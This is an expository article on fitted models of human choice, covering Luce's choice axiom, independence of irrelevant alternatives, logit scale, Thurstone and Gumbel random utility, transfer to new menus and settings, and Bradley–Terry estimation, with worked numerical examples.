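# Transferring fitted models of human choice to new menus, places, environments and tasks

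## What is carried over, and what can change

A choice model is a formula that gives the probability that a person will pick each available option. Researchers fit the formula to recorded choices, then use it to forecast other choices. Transport planners do this with journeys to work, marketing firms with purchases, and experimental economists with gambles and laboratory games. The forecast is often for a situation unlike the recorded one, such as a shop with different goods, another town, or the same road after a bridge has closed. The forecaster then carries over part of the fitted model and assumes that this part stays the same in the new situation, so the accuracy of the forecast depends on whether it does.

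Most of this work grew out of a rule that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. In the textbook chapter *Logit*, Train (2012) calls the model built on this rule by far the easiest and most widely used of its kind. The economist Daniel McFadden, who drew on Luce, recalled in Access Magazine that in 1971 he proposed forecasting travel person by person instead of zone by zone, so that planners could predict the effects of rerouting a bus line. He tested the method by forecasting ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's electric railway, before it opened.

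### Three options and one rule

A menu is the set of options open to a person on one occasion. Luce's rule gives each option a positive weight, and the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on the menu. If options a, b and c have weights 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities on the full menu are 4/7 (57%), 2/7 and 1/7. Removing c without changing the other weights raises the probability of a to 4/6 (67%) and that of b to 2/6.

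Both probabilities rose, but a is still twice as likely as b. This illustrates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is on the menu. The rule comes from IIA, because Luce's choice axiom is equivalent to it, as *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out.

IIA is very convenient for forecasters. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, shows that under IIA the ratios on one full menu determine the probabilities on every smaller menu. Adding a fourth option requires only its weight relative to the others. But he also points out that choices from a single menu contain no evidence about how the probabilities shift when the menu changes. Someone who has only seen this person choose among all three options can fit the weights 4, 2 and 1 perfectly well, but those data give no grounds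 for the probability of 4/6 that IIA implies when the option with weight 1 is removed.

### Utility, scale and the option constant

Every positive number is the exponential of some other number, so a second way of writing the rule is always available. A utility is a number for how much an option is worth to the person, all benefits and costs included. Give a, b and c the utilities 1.39, 0.69 and 0, the natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1, and let *s* be a positive number that multiplies all of them:

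P(i) = exp(*s* × u_i) / Σ_j exp(*s* × u_j)

where the sum runs over the menu. This is the logit model. Researchers in machine learning know the same formula as softmax or the Boltzmann rule. The multiplier *s* is the scale. At a scale of 1 the formula gives back the weights 4, 2 and 1, and doubling the scale squares each of them.

| Option | Utility | Weight, scale 1 | Probability | Weight, scale 2 | Probability |
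|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.39 | 4 | 4/7 (57%) | 16 | 16/21 (76%) |
| b | 0.69 | 2 | 2/7 (29%) | 4 | 4/21 (19%) |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1/7 (14%) | 1 | 1/21 (5%) |

The person's ranking is the same in both halves of the table, but she follows it more consistently in one than in the other. At a scale of zero she would pick each option a third of the time, and at a very large scale she would almost always pick option *a*. The usual explanation of the formula is that a person's utility for an option has a part the researcher can model and a random part, and that she picks the option with the highest total. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter of a guide to travel modelling, gives the variance of the random part as π²/(6*s*²), where *s* is the scale, so doubling the scale cuts the variance to a quarter.

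Researchers cannot separate scale from utility using recorded choices alone. A person with utilities of 2.77, 1.39 and 0 and a scale of 1 behaves exactly like the person in the right half of the table. Betancourt, who divides by a noise parameter where the formula above multiplies by a scale, derives the same redundancy for any set of options. This is harmless within one data set, where researchers fix the scale at 1, but it matters when there are two. If travel time has a larger coefficient in one town than in another, people in the first town may dislike delay more, or they may choose more consistently. The basic logit model excludes the second possibility. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025), a set of course slides, lists among the model's core assumptions that the extent of the noise is the same across all observations.

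Researchers compare two candidate models by their log-likelihoods. A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero are better. Suppose the person chose seven times from the full menu, taking a four times, b twice and c once. The log-likelihood of these choices is −6.69 under the model with scale 1, −7.45 under the model with scale 2, and −7.69 under a model that gives all three options equal chances.

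So far each weight has belonged to a named option. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) reserves the name "Luce choice model" for this form, in which the items are distinct and the menus vary. It separates this from the logit models of econometrics, where the options have characteristics that vary from one observation to the next. In those logit models, utility is usually a weighted sum of the characteristics, or attributes. In an example from TFResource, a member of a household with an income of $50,000 can drive alone in 30 minutes, share a car in 35 or take public transport in 50. Each minute lowers utility by 0.02, and income raises the utility of the two car options. Driving alone also gets a constant 1.1, and sharing 0.8. The resulting utilities are 0.9 for driving alone, 0.4 for sharing and −1.0 for public transport, which give probabilities of 57%, 35% and 9%.

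The flat amounts are option constants. They represent everything besides the measured attributes that makes an option more or less attractive, such as comfort or habit. They have meaning only relative to a base option, because adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the probabilities. Here the base option is public transport, with a constant of zero.

Unlike weights attached to named options, attributes let a forecaster predict choices involving options that have not yet been observed. Suppose a new timetable cuts the trip by public transport from 50 minutes to 30. Its utility rises from −1.0 to −0.6, and the probability of choosing it rises from 9% to 12%. This forecast requires no data on people choosing the faster service. It does assume that each minute will still reduce utility by 0.02, and that the new timetable has not also changed whatever the constants stand for.

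### When the setting changes

The source setting is where researchers fitted the model, and the target setting is where they want to predict. A common check uses only source data: researchers fit the model to some of the data and score it on the rest. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes this from prediction in a new domain, where the data used for fitting and the data used for scoring come from different distributions. A good score on held-back source data is evidence of how well the model predicts more choices of the same sort. The relevant measure for a model carried to a new setting is its transfer error, which is its prediction error on target data after fitting on source data.

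Changing the menu looks like the mildest change. When an insurer withdraws one plan and goes on selling four others, the forecaster keeps the weights of the four and recalculates their shares. A plan that no one has sold yet has no weight, so the forecaster holds the attribute coefficients fixed, such as the value of a lower premium or a smaller deductible, and uses them to calculate the new plan's utility. Liang describes a similar task, estimating what people would pay for one set of insurance plans from the demand for a different set, as typical of economics. The option constant is the weak point of this method because it covers what the attributes leave out.

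The people, place or date can change while the menu stays the same. Liang gives the example of a development economist who must forecast how many people in one Indian village will take up microfinance, using data from other villages. The simplest approach is to carry over every coefficient and treat people in different villages as interchangeable. A more cautious approach keeps the coefficients on price and loan size but lets the constants and the scale differ, which requires at least some local data. An even more cautious approach keeps only the form of the model. For example, Liang describes populations that are all risk-averse but to different degrees, so the same formula applies to each with a different value for the risk-aversion parameter.

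The consequences of actions can change while the actions stay the same. Suppose a driver turns left at the same junction every evening, and a model fitted to those evenings gives the left turn a high utility. Then the bridge down that road closes. She presumably still wants to get home soon, but turning left no longer helps. For sequential choices, researchers separate the reward, the immediate value of an action in a given state, from the value of what follows. They hold the reward fixed and recalculate which actions lead to it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives transfer to new environments as one reason to infer a reward instead of copying a policy, the rule that links each state to an action. The forecaster must also make assumptions about how the driver plans, including whether she knows the bridge is closed.

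The most ambitious kind of transfer keeps only a trait of the person, while the options, actions and consequences all change. For example, a financial adviser asks a client to choose between imaginary gambles, infers how averse she is to risk, and predicts what she will do with her savings. This assumes that the same degree of risk aversion affects both choices. Liang cautions that transfer may fail even across a smaller change, because a model that accurately predicts how people value gambles with two outcomes may do worse when there are more. Betancourt notes that the utilities behind hypothetical choices may also differ from those behind actual ones, so surveys and sales records can imply different preferences for the same people.

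In practice, these changes occur together. A new town has different people, bus routes and journey times, so if the forecast fails there, it may be hard to tell which assumption was wrong.

### Predicting choices and recovering values

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) argues that predicting people's choices is a different task from finding out what they value and serving it. The two are easily confused because the numbers in a fitted choice model are called utilities. The paper's example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, which he has kept in check by buying only a few small bags. Because he eats whatever is in front of him, the pantry starts ordering large bags, and he eats those too. The predictions are right every time, but he ends up eating more Doritos than he wants to. The fitted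 utility of Doritos accurately predicts what he does with an open bag but misstates how much he wants them in his kitchen. More records of his eating would improve the predictions without correcting that error.

Self-control is only one source of the problem. An algorithm that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, and Kleinberg et al. cite a finding that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm that predicted the radiologists' diagnoses perfectly would also reproduce the errors they make when tired.

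The pantry example is invented, but Kleinberg et al. also report an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022). Facebook's Feed algorithm ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. It placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors accounted for the user's interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. People may report the attitude they would like to have, but two other results make the gap between the rankings and the survey answers harder to dismiss. The auditors did not find the pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where users choose more deliberately, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Both results fit the view that what people click on quickly differs from what they want on reflection.

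Armstrong and Mindermann consider the extreme case, in which an observer already predicts a person's behaviour without error. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a planner, which turns what the person wants into what she does, biases included. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour under some planner. They prove it by choosing a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. They then construct three readings of any given behaviour. The person may want nothing and act by rote, want exactly what she does and pursue it competently, or want the opposite and always act against it.

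The example of a, b and c also allows a perverse reading. If the sign of every utility is reversed, so that c is the best option and a the worst, and the scale is set to −1, the two minus signs cancel. The weights are again 4, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are the same on every menu. Passing tests on new menus, however many, therefore gives no evidence about which of the two readings is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot rule out perverse planners, however implausible they seem, by preferring the simpler explanation. Reversing both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description, and the rote and competent readings are among the shortest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's aims and often agree, but take this as a sign that people share assumptions that do not come from behaviour alone. The logit model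 builds in such an assumption by treating the scale as positive and departures from the best option as random noise. This may fairly describe someone choosing between two similar bus routes, but not the pantry owner, who departs from his own wishes in the same direction every time.

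## Luce's axiom and the rule that follows from it

Luce's 1959 monograph starts from one condition on choice probabilities, the choice axiom, rather than from utilities or noise. The weights follow from the axiom as a theorem. Under the axiom, a person facing a long menu behaves as if she first narrowed it to a shorter one, then chose from the shorter menu exactly as she would if it were the only one offered.

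### The axiom

Write P(R; S) for the probability that someone choosing from menu S picks an option in the set R. Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, sets out the axiom as it stands in the monograph. Let T be a menu, S a smaller menu within it, and R a set of options within S. The axiom has two clauses:

- If, for every pair of options in T, she sometimes picks each one over the other, then P(R; T) = P(R; S) × P(S; T).
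- If T contains options x and y such that she never picks x when only x and y are on offer, then P(R; T) = P(R without x; T without x).

If a chooser's weights for options a, b and c are 4, 2 and 1, she picks a or b from the full menu T with probability 6/7, and she picks a from the pair S = {a, b} with probability 4/6. The product, 4/7, is her probability of picking a from T, as the first clause requires. If she never picks x over y when offered just those two, the second clause lets a forecaster remove x from any menu that includes y before calculating anything else.

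### From the axiom to the weights

Suppose for now that she sometimes picks each option over every other when offered only those two, so that only the first clause applies. Then she must also sometimes pick each option from larger menus. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* gives the argument in its appendix. If she never picked b from T, then P(b; T) would be zero. But by the axiom, P(b; T) = P(b; {b, c}) × P({b, c}; T) for any other option c in T. The first factor is positive, so the second must be zero, and she never picks c from T either. Since c could be any other option in T, she would pick nothing from T, which is impossible.

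This makes it safe to divide by any of these probabilities. Take two options a and b that are both in S. The axiom gives

P(a; T) = P(a; S) × P(S; T)

P(b; T) = P(b; S) × P(S; T)

and dividing the first line by the second cancels the common factor:

P(a; T) / P(b; T) = P(a; S) / P(b; S)

This is the constant ratio, or IIA. The converse also holds. If all the ratios agree, each option in S has a probability on T that is a fixed multiple of its probability on S. The probabilities on S add up to 1, so the multiple is P(S; T), which gives the first clause.

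To derive the weights from the axiom, let T contain every option and set v(i) = P(i; T). On any smaller menu S, the axiom gives P(i; S) = P(i; T) / P(S; T), which is v(i) divided by the sum of the weights of the options in S. Any other weights that give the same probabilities must have the same ratios, so they can differ from these only by a common factor. For example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as weights of 400, 200 and 100.

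### The product rule for pairs

Many experiments offer only two options at a time. The first clause has no force there, because a pair contains no smaller menu that still leaves a choice. For pairs, Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes published a different condition in 1965, the product rule. For any three options,

P(a over b) × P(b over c) × P(c over a) = P(b over a) × P(c over b) × P(a over c)

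With weights 4, 2 and 1, the left side is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 and the right side is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5. Both equal 4/45. The left side is the probability that three separate choices form the cycle a over b, b over c and c over a, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. A person's noisy choices will sometimes form such a cycle, and the rule requires the two directions to be equally likely.

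Choices can follow a clear ranking and still break the rule. Suppose she picks a over b, b over c and a over c, each two times in three. The products are then 4/27 and 2/27, but the rule requires them to be equal. No weights can fit these choices, because the first two pairs make the weight of a four times that of c, and the third makes it only twice.

### When the data cover only some menus

Luce's own theorem requires choice probabilities for every menu, and the theorem with the product rule requires them for every pair. Ten options make 45 pairs and 1,013 menus of two or more. To estimate the probabilities from 20 choices per menu, a researcher would need 900 choices from each person for the pairs alone and more than 20,000 for the full set.

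Data from fewer menus can satisfy both the choice axiom and the product rule and still contradict Luce's rule. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives an example with four options and data on four menus: {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. The choice axiom doesn't constrain these data, because none of the pairs lies inside the triple. The product rule doesn't either, because no three of the options have all their pairs in the data. Suppose someone picks a over d four times in five and b over d two times in three. Under Luce's rule, a then has four times the weight of d and b has twice the weight of d, so she must choose a twice as often as b from {a, b, c}. Equal shares for a and b in that menu would refute the rule.

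Their general product rule covers every such case. It applies to any loop of options in which each step connects two options on the same menu. The product of the choice probabilities along the loop must be the same in both directions. In the example, the loop runs from a to b through the triple, from b to d, and from d back to a. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that a data set fits Luce's rule if and only if every loop satisfies the product rule. To build the weights, they pick one option as a reference and multiply probability ratios along a chain of menus from each option to it. If every loop satisfies the rule, all chains from a given option produce the same weight.

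An experimenter can therefore check her choice of menus before collecting any data. If a chain of overlapping menus links every option to every other, she will be able to compare all the weights. If the menus form loops of the right kind, with more than one menu in them, the data could also show the rule to be wrong. In a "star" design, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm describe as common in economics and psychology, participants compare one reference option with each of the others in turn. This links all the options but forms no loops, so any frequencies will fit Luce's rule perfectly, and the fit is no evidence for the axiom. Clithero's 2018 experiment collected its choice frequencies this way, though testing the rule was not its purpose.

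Adding one well-chosen menu to a star creates a loop. Two data sets that cannot test the rule separately may be able to test it together. For example, one laboratory might have data on {a, b} and {a, c}, and another on {b, d} and {c, d}. Neither data set has a loop, but together they form one that passes through all four options. Adding menus does not always improve a design. In the four-menu example, the experimenter could drop {b, d} and save the cost, because all four options would still be linked and each of the three remaining menus would still help to test the rule. These results apply to exact probabilities. Observed frequencies differ from those probabilities by chance, so a real test must allow for sampling error.

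### Options a person never picks

*General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who usually picks wine over beer but sometimes picks beer. She sometimes picks soda over beer but never picks it over wine. Under Luce's rule with positive weights, she would sometimes pick soda over wine. Giving soda a weight of zero would match her choices between soda and wine, but then she would never pick soda over beer.

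Suppose Alice picks wine over beer nine times in ten, and beer over soda nine times in ten. The weights are then 81 for wine, 9 for beer and 1 for soda. The second clause of Luce's axiom covers this case. Soda drops out of the full menu because wine is there, so she picks wine nine times in ten and beer once. Horan shows that Luce's axiom, together with two conditions on how the pairs fit together, amounts to a two-stage rule: first discard some options, then apply the weights to the rest. Both stages use the same scale, so an option is discarded when its weight is too far below a rival's, as soda's is here. This answers critics of the time, who thought Luce's treatment of zero probabilities was artificial.

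An option that is never chosen in the data can still have a positive probability. With weights of 81 for wine and 1 for soda, someone who follows the plain rule picks soda once in 82 choices on average, so she has a 61% chance of never picking it in a sample of 40. Horan gives two interpretations of the discarding stage. One is that the sample is small, and the other is that the person ignores options too unlikely to turn out best. If Alice went on choosing for a year, she would probably pick soda at some point under the first interpretation but never under the second.

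Zeros also complicate the design of experiments. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm apply the general product rule only to options that people sometimes pick. If nobody picks an option from a menu, the experimenter can lose a link or loop she needed, and she can't know in advance whether this will happen.

### The second route: add noise and take the highest total

In 1927, before Luce's axiom, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person adds a normally distributed random term to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) traces how the two theories converged. Luce noticed in 1959 that they give almost the same probabilities for choices between two options. If someone picks a over b and b over c, each two times in three, Thurstone's normal version predicts that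 she picks a over c 81% of the time, and Luce's rule predicts 80%.

Holman and Marley found a distribution that makes the match exact on menus of any size. It is the Gumbel distribution, which Yellott calls the double exponential, and it gives a random term X a probability of exp(−exp(−x)) of falling below x. Their proof turns the choice into a race. Let Y be the waiting time for a random event that happens on average once an hour. Then −ln Y has a Gumbel distribution. Write each utility as the logarithm of a weight, u_i = ln v_i, so that the total for option i is

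ln v_i − ln Y_i = ln(v_i / Y_i)

The highest total belongs to the option with the smallest Y_i / v_i. Dividing a waiting time by v_i makes the event v_i times as frequent. Each option therefore has its own random event, which comes at the rate v_i, and the person picks the option whose event comes first. The probability that this is option i is

∫ v_i exp(−v_i t) × Π_{j≠i} exp(−v_j t) dt = v_i / Σ_j v_j

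where the integral runs over all times t from zero, and its two parts stand for option i's event arriving at t and for no other event having arrived by then. With weights 4, 2 and 1, seven events arrive in an average hour and four of them belong to a, so a comes first with probability 4/7. If the random terms are smaller by a factor *s*, the weights become exp(*s* × u_i), and this is the logit formula with scale *s*.

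Until the 1970s, it was not known whether any other distribution would do the same. Yellott and McFadden independently proved that none would, each with extra assumptions, and Yellott's 1977 paper gives the sharpest version. It requires the random terms to be independent and to follow the same distribution. It also requires the difference between two terms to vary smoothly over the whole number line, so no choice is ever certain. Under these conditions, the model allows exactly the same choice probabilities as Luce's axiom on all menus made from three or more options if and only if the terms are Gumbel.

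The condition "three or more" is needed because other distributions give the same choice probabilities on pairs. The simplest is the reversed Gumbel distribution, which has its long tail on the left. The table gives the probabilities for utilities of ln 4, ln 2 and 0.

| Choice | Gumbel terms | Reversed Gumbel terms |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 67% | 67% |
| b over c | 67% | 67% |
| a over c | 80% | 80% |
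| a, b, c from the full menu | 57%, 29%, 14% | 61%, 29%, 10% |

A researcher with unlimited data on pairs would find that both people satisfy the product rule exactly. She could not tell from those data which person she was studying, and Luce's rule would give the wrong forecast for one of them on the full menu. So a successful test on pairs supports forecasts for other pairs, but gives much less support to forecasts for longer menus.

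Three options are not always enough to distinguish two distributions. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* extends a counterexample Yellott published in 1978. For any number of options *n*, there are two different types of distribution that no experiment with *n* options can tell apart, although an experiment with *n* + 1 can. For technical reasons, this problem does not affect the Gumbel distribution. Independence is still required, however. Yellott shows that adding the same random amount to every total changes the terms' distribution but never changes which total is highest, so without independence the choices cannot determine the distribution.

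Yellott also looked for a reason to expect Gumbel terms. Suppose a person can have a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk. Now suppose she is offered five identical servings of each but may still take only one. It seems reasonable that her probability of having coffee should stay the same. Yellott proved that among Thurstone's models only the Gumbel version guarantees this for every number of servings. With *k* servings of each drink, the best of a drink's *k* Gumbel draws is distributed like a single draw plus ln *k*, so all three drinks gain the same amount and the choice probabilities don't change.

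That is a weaker and more appealing assumption than the axiom. But the derivation also assumes that each cup of coffee gets its own independent random term, which is odd when she cannot tell the cups apart. Under this assumption, adding cups of coffee without adding more of anything else makes her more likely to choose coffee, a weakness that the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. The random-utility derivation therefore gives no independent support for Luce's rule, because anyone who doubts the rule can doubt the independence of the terms for the same reason.

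### A standard of rationality or a description of behaviour

In a 1977 retrospective, quoted at the start of *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Luce wrote that perhaps the axiom's greatest strength was "as a canon of probabilistic rationality". He saw it as the probabilistic form of a principle from the economist Kenneth Arrow, that options a person would not choose should not affect her choice among the rest. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites the same retrospective for its discussion of experiments in which people broke the rule. So Luce was defending the axiom as a standard of rationality when the evidence for it as a description of people's choices was already mixed.

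The *Canon* paper makes his claim precise. It uses a simpler version of the axiom, from 1957, which applies the product equation to every menu and has no clause for deleting options. The paper proves that this version is equivalent to two conditions together. The first is Arrow's condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under it, if a shorter menu keeps any of the options a person might pick from a longer one, then the ones it keeps are exactly the options she might pick from the shorter menu. The second condition is that the options' probabilities on the shorter menu are their probabilities on the longer one, rescaled to add up to 1. Together, the conditions describe a person who first finds the best options and then breaks ties among them at random, with fixed weights.

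The theorem is correct, but it gives less support to forecasters' use of the rule than the word "canon" suggests. In a logit model every option has some chance of being chosen, so by this account every option counts as one of the best. The first condition then holds trivially, and the weights 4, 2 and 1 describe only how the chooser breaks a three-way tie. The theorem also excludes Alice, though it is hard to say what she is doing wrong. She never picks soda over wine, so soda has a probability of zero on the full menu. But she sometimes picks soda over beer, so the equation can produce that zero only if she never picks beer from the full menu either. Her choices between wine and beer rule that out.

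Gul and colleagues interpret the weights as measures of how desirable the options are. They attribute randomness in choice to people's limited attention and reasoning, not to measurement error. They derive Luce's rule from a consistency condition on sets of options. If a person is more likely to pick from A than from B when the alternatives are those in C, the same must be true when the alternatives are those in D. In a rich enough setting, only Luce's rule satisfies this condition. Richness is a strong requirement, because for any set of options and any probability between 0 and 1, there must be other options against which the person picks from the set with exactly that probability. With only a handful of options, other rules can satisfy the condition too.

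The weights therefore measure desirability in one account and describe tie-breaking habits in the other, and no record of choices that fits the rule can show which account is right. A forecaster doesn't need to know which is right, but she does need people to behave as the axiom says. An argument that they ought to is not evidence that they do. The argument also doesn't cover every case, since in Debreu's example a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of her bus violates the axiom without making a mistake.

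### What the axiom allows a forecaster to carry over

If the axiom holds, weights learned on some menus give the probabilities on every other menu made from the same options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm state exactly when the source menus are sufficient. Every option on the target menu must appear in the source data, and chains of overlapping source menus must link the options that appear together on the target menu. Suppose the source menus are {a, b}, {b, d} and {c, d}, and a person picks a over b two times in three, b over d two times in three, and c and d equally often. The odds of a over c are then 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, so she should pick a 80% of the time on the new menu {a, c}. Without {b, d}, no chain would link a to c, and the data would be consistent with any probability for {a, c}. Even with {b, d}, the three source menus contain no loop, so the axiom could not be tested until she chose from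 {a, c}.

The axiom relates one chooser's choices from different menus and does not restrict anyone else's weights. A group's combined choices can violate it even when every member obeys it. For example, if one person gives a, b and c the weights 8, 1 and 1, and another gives them 1, 1 and 8, their combined choices from the full menu favour a over b by 4.5 to 1. When c is removed, the ratio falls to about 2.3 to 1, although both people still obey the axiom.

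The axiom also does not specify where the weights come from. It is compatible with every formula that links weights to attributes, so it cannot be used to choose a formula for an insurance plan that no one has sold yet. Nor does it fix the scale of the weights, which reflects how consistently a person chooses. Someone who chooses more consistently at home than in a noisy shop can satisfy the axiom in both places, but a forecast that carries her weights from one to the other will be wrong.

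## Fitting the rule to observed choices

Luce's axiom implies that options have weights but does not specify their values, so a forecaster has to estimate them from recorded choices. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the values that give those choices the highest log-likelihood.

### A log-likelihood with one peak

Suppose each option's utility is a weighted sum of its attributes, and fix the scale at 1. On any one occasion, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen option is its utility minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials over the menu. Adding up the occasions gives the log-likelihood:

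L(β) = Σ_n ( u_n(chosen) − ln Σ_j exp(u_nj) )

Here β stands for the coefficients on the attributes, n indexes the occasions, and j indexes the options available on occasion n. The menu can differ between occasions.

McFadden showed in 1974 that the logit log-likelihood is concave under fairly weak conditions if utility is linear in the coefficients, according to teaching notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university. A search for its highest point therefore can't get stuck on a false peak, as it can with many statistical models. For example, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the coefficient on travel time is the total travel time of the options people chose minus the total the model predicts. Raising the coefficient moves predicted choices towards slower options, which raises the predicted total and lowers the slope. A curve whose slope only ever falls has at most one peak.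 The same argument works for several coefficients at once, because moving in a straight line through their possible values changes every utility at a constant rate.

At the peak the slope is zero, so the predicted total travel time equals the recorded total. An option constant is the coefficient on an attribute that is 1 for that option and 0 for all others, so the predicted number of people choosing that option also equals the actual number. A logit model with a constant for every option except the base therefore reproduces the market shares in its source data exactly, however wrong its other coefficients are, so matching those shares is no evidence that the model will predict well elsewhere.

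### Comparing options in pairs

When every menu has two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Its uses include ranking chess players and learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs.

Suppose someone picks a over b in 60 of 100 comparisons. The log-likelihood is 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking a. It is highest when p is 0.6. The odds are then 60/40 = 1.5, so the difference in utility is ln 1.5, about 0.41. The log-likelihood there is −67.3, compared with −69.3 for a difference of zero and −69.1 for a difference of 0.8. The peak is so flat that the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.20. A 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the weight of a could be almost the same as that of b or more than twice as large.

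With three options there is usually no formula for the answer, but a simple iteration finds it. At the peak, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives Zermelo's scheme, which rearranges this condition:

new v_i = W_i / Σ_j ( N_ij / (v_i + v_j) )

W_i is the number of comparisons option i won, N_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the weights on the right are the current ones. Suppose someone compares each pair of a, b and c 30 times and picks a over b, b over c and a over c 20 times each. Option a then has 40 wins, b has 30 and c has 20. If the weights start out equal, the first round changes the weight of a to 40/(30/2 + 30/2) = 1.33, that of b to 1 and that of c to 0.67. The table shows the weights rescaled after each round so that b has a weight of 1.

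| Round | a | b | c | Ratio of a to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.52 |
| Limit | 1.60 | 1 | 0.63 | 2.55 |

These frequencies break the product rule, so no weights can match them. The iteration still returns weights, which imply that she picks a over b and b over c 62% of the time each, and a over c 72% of the time, when the observed figure was 67% for all three. With only 30 comparisons per pair, chance could easily produce gaps this large, but the iteration would also have returned weights if the gaps had been much larger.

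Hunter proves that every round raises the log-likelihood. He also extends the scheme to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices from shrinking menus, so it works for single choices from longer menus too. In each round, an option's new weight is the number of times people chose it, divided by the sum of 1/(total current weight of the menu) over every occasion when it was available.

Zermelo's scheme can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same condition differently and gets the same estimates sooner. In his simulations with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, his version needed 12 rounds on average, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's. The speed depends on updating the weights one at a time and using each new value immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for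 the Bradley–Terry model*, show that Newman's version may never converge if all the weights are updated at the same time.

### When an estimate exists

The estimate is unique and finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other at least once, a condition Ford published in 1957. Hunter explains that this condition can fail in two ways. Either no chain of comparisons links the groups, or one group won every comparison between them. In the second case, doubling all the winning group's weights always raises the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum.

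The simplest example of the second failure is an option that is always chosen. Suppose a is chosen over b ten times out of ten. The log-likelihood is −0.49 if the utilities differ by 3 and −0.07 if they differ by 5, and it keeps rising towards zero as the difference grows. The fitting program will still report some large difference, which depends on when it stopped. The same can happen with attribute coefficients. If every traveller in the data took the cheapest route, the log-likelihood would keep rising as the cost coefficient became more negative.

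Researchers often delete the options that cause the problem. Hunter fitted his model to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, after removing four drivers who came last in every race they entered. This leaves the forecaster with no estimate for those drivers, even though their results were informative. Newman instead adds a prior, a starting assumption about how far apart the utilities are likely to be. His prior has the same effect as giving every option one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average option. If a beat b ten times out of ten, the estimated probability that a wins again is 94%. The data show that b seldom wins, but b's estimated 6% chance depends heavily on the prior, and so does any forecast of how often people will pick b.

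A researcher can check Ford's condition only once she has the results. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, work out in advance how likely it is to hold. The probability depends on which options people compare, how often, and how far apart the compared options are in utility. Comparisons that one option almost always wins add little to it. Suppose wine, beer and soda have weights of 81, 9 and 1, and an experimenter can run 20 comparisons. If all 20 are between wine and soda, there is a 78% chance that soda never wins and she gets no finite estimate. If she instead makes ten between wine and beer and ten between beer and soda, she also learns about beer, and her chance of a finite estimate rises from 22% to 42%.

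A finite estimate may still be poor. In Hunter's results, a driver who ran one race and came fourth has an estimated utility of 4.15 (standard error 1.57), higher than the 2.08 (standard error 1.05) for Mark Martin, who finished twelfth on average over 36 races.

### What choices leave undetermined

Adding the same constant to every utility changes no probabilities, so researchers fix the overall level by convention, setting either one option's utility or the sum of all utilities to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that Ford's condition guarantees a unique estimate under any linear constraint that rules out such a common shift. But the choice of constraint affects the reported standard errors. Hunter measured every driver against one who had run a single race, which is largely why even drivers with 36 races have standard errors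 of about 1.05.

Researchers cannot separate utility from scale using choices from one data set, but Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, points out that the scale still exists and matters when someone applies the model. The scale cancels in the ratio of two coefficients because it multiplies both. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, fitted a logit model to a Danish survey in which people chose between two routes. The coefficients were −0.0365 per minute and −0.0578 per krone, so an hour of travel time was worth about 38 kroner. A planner who needs only this trade-off can ignore the scale, but predicting the share of drivers on each route requires it. Estimating how the scale differs between two data sets requires assuming that at least some coefficients are the same in both.

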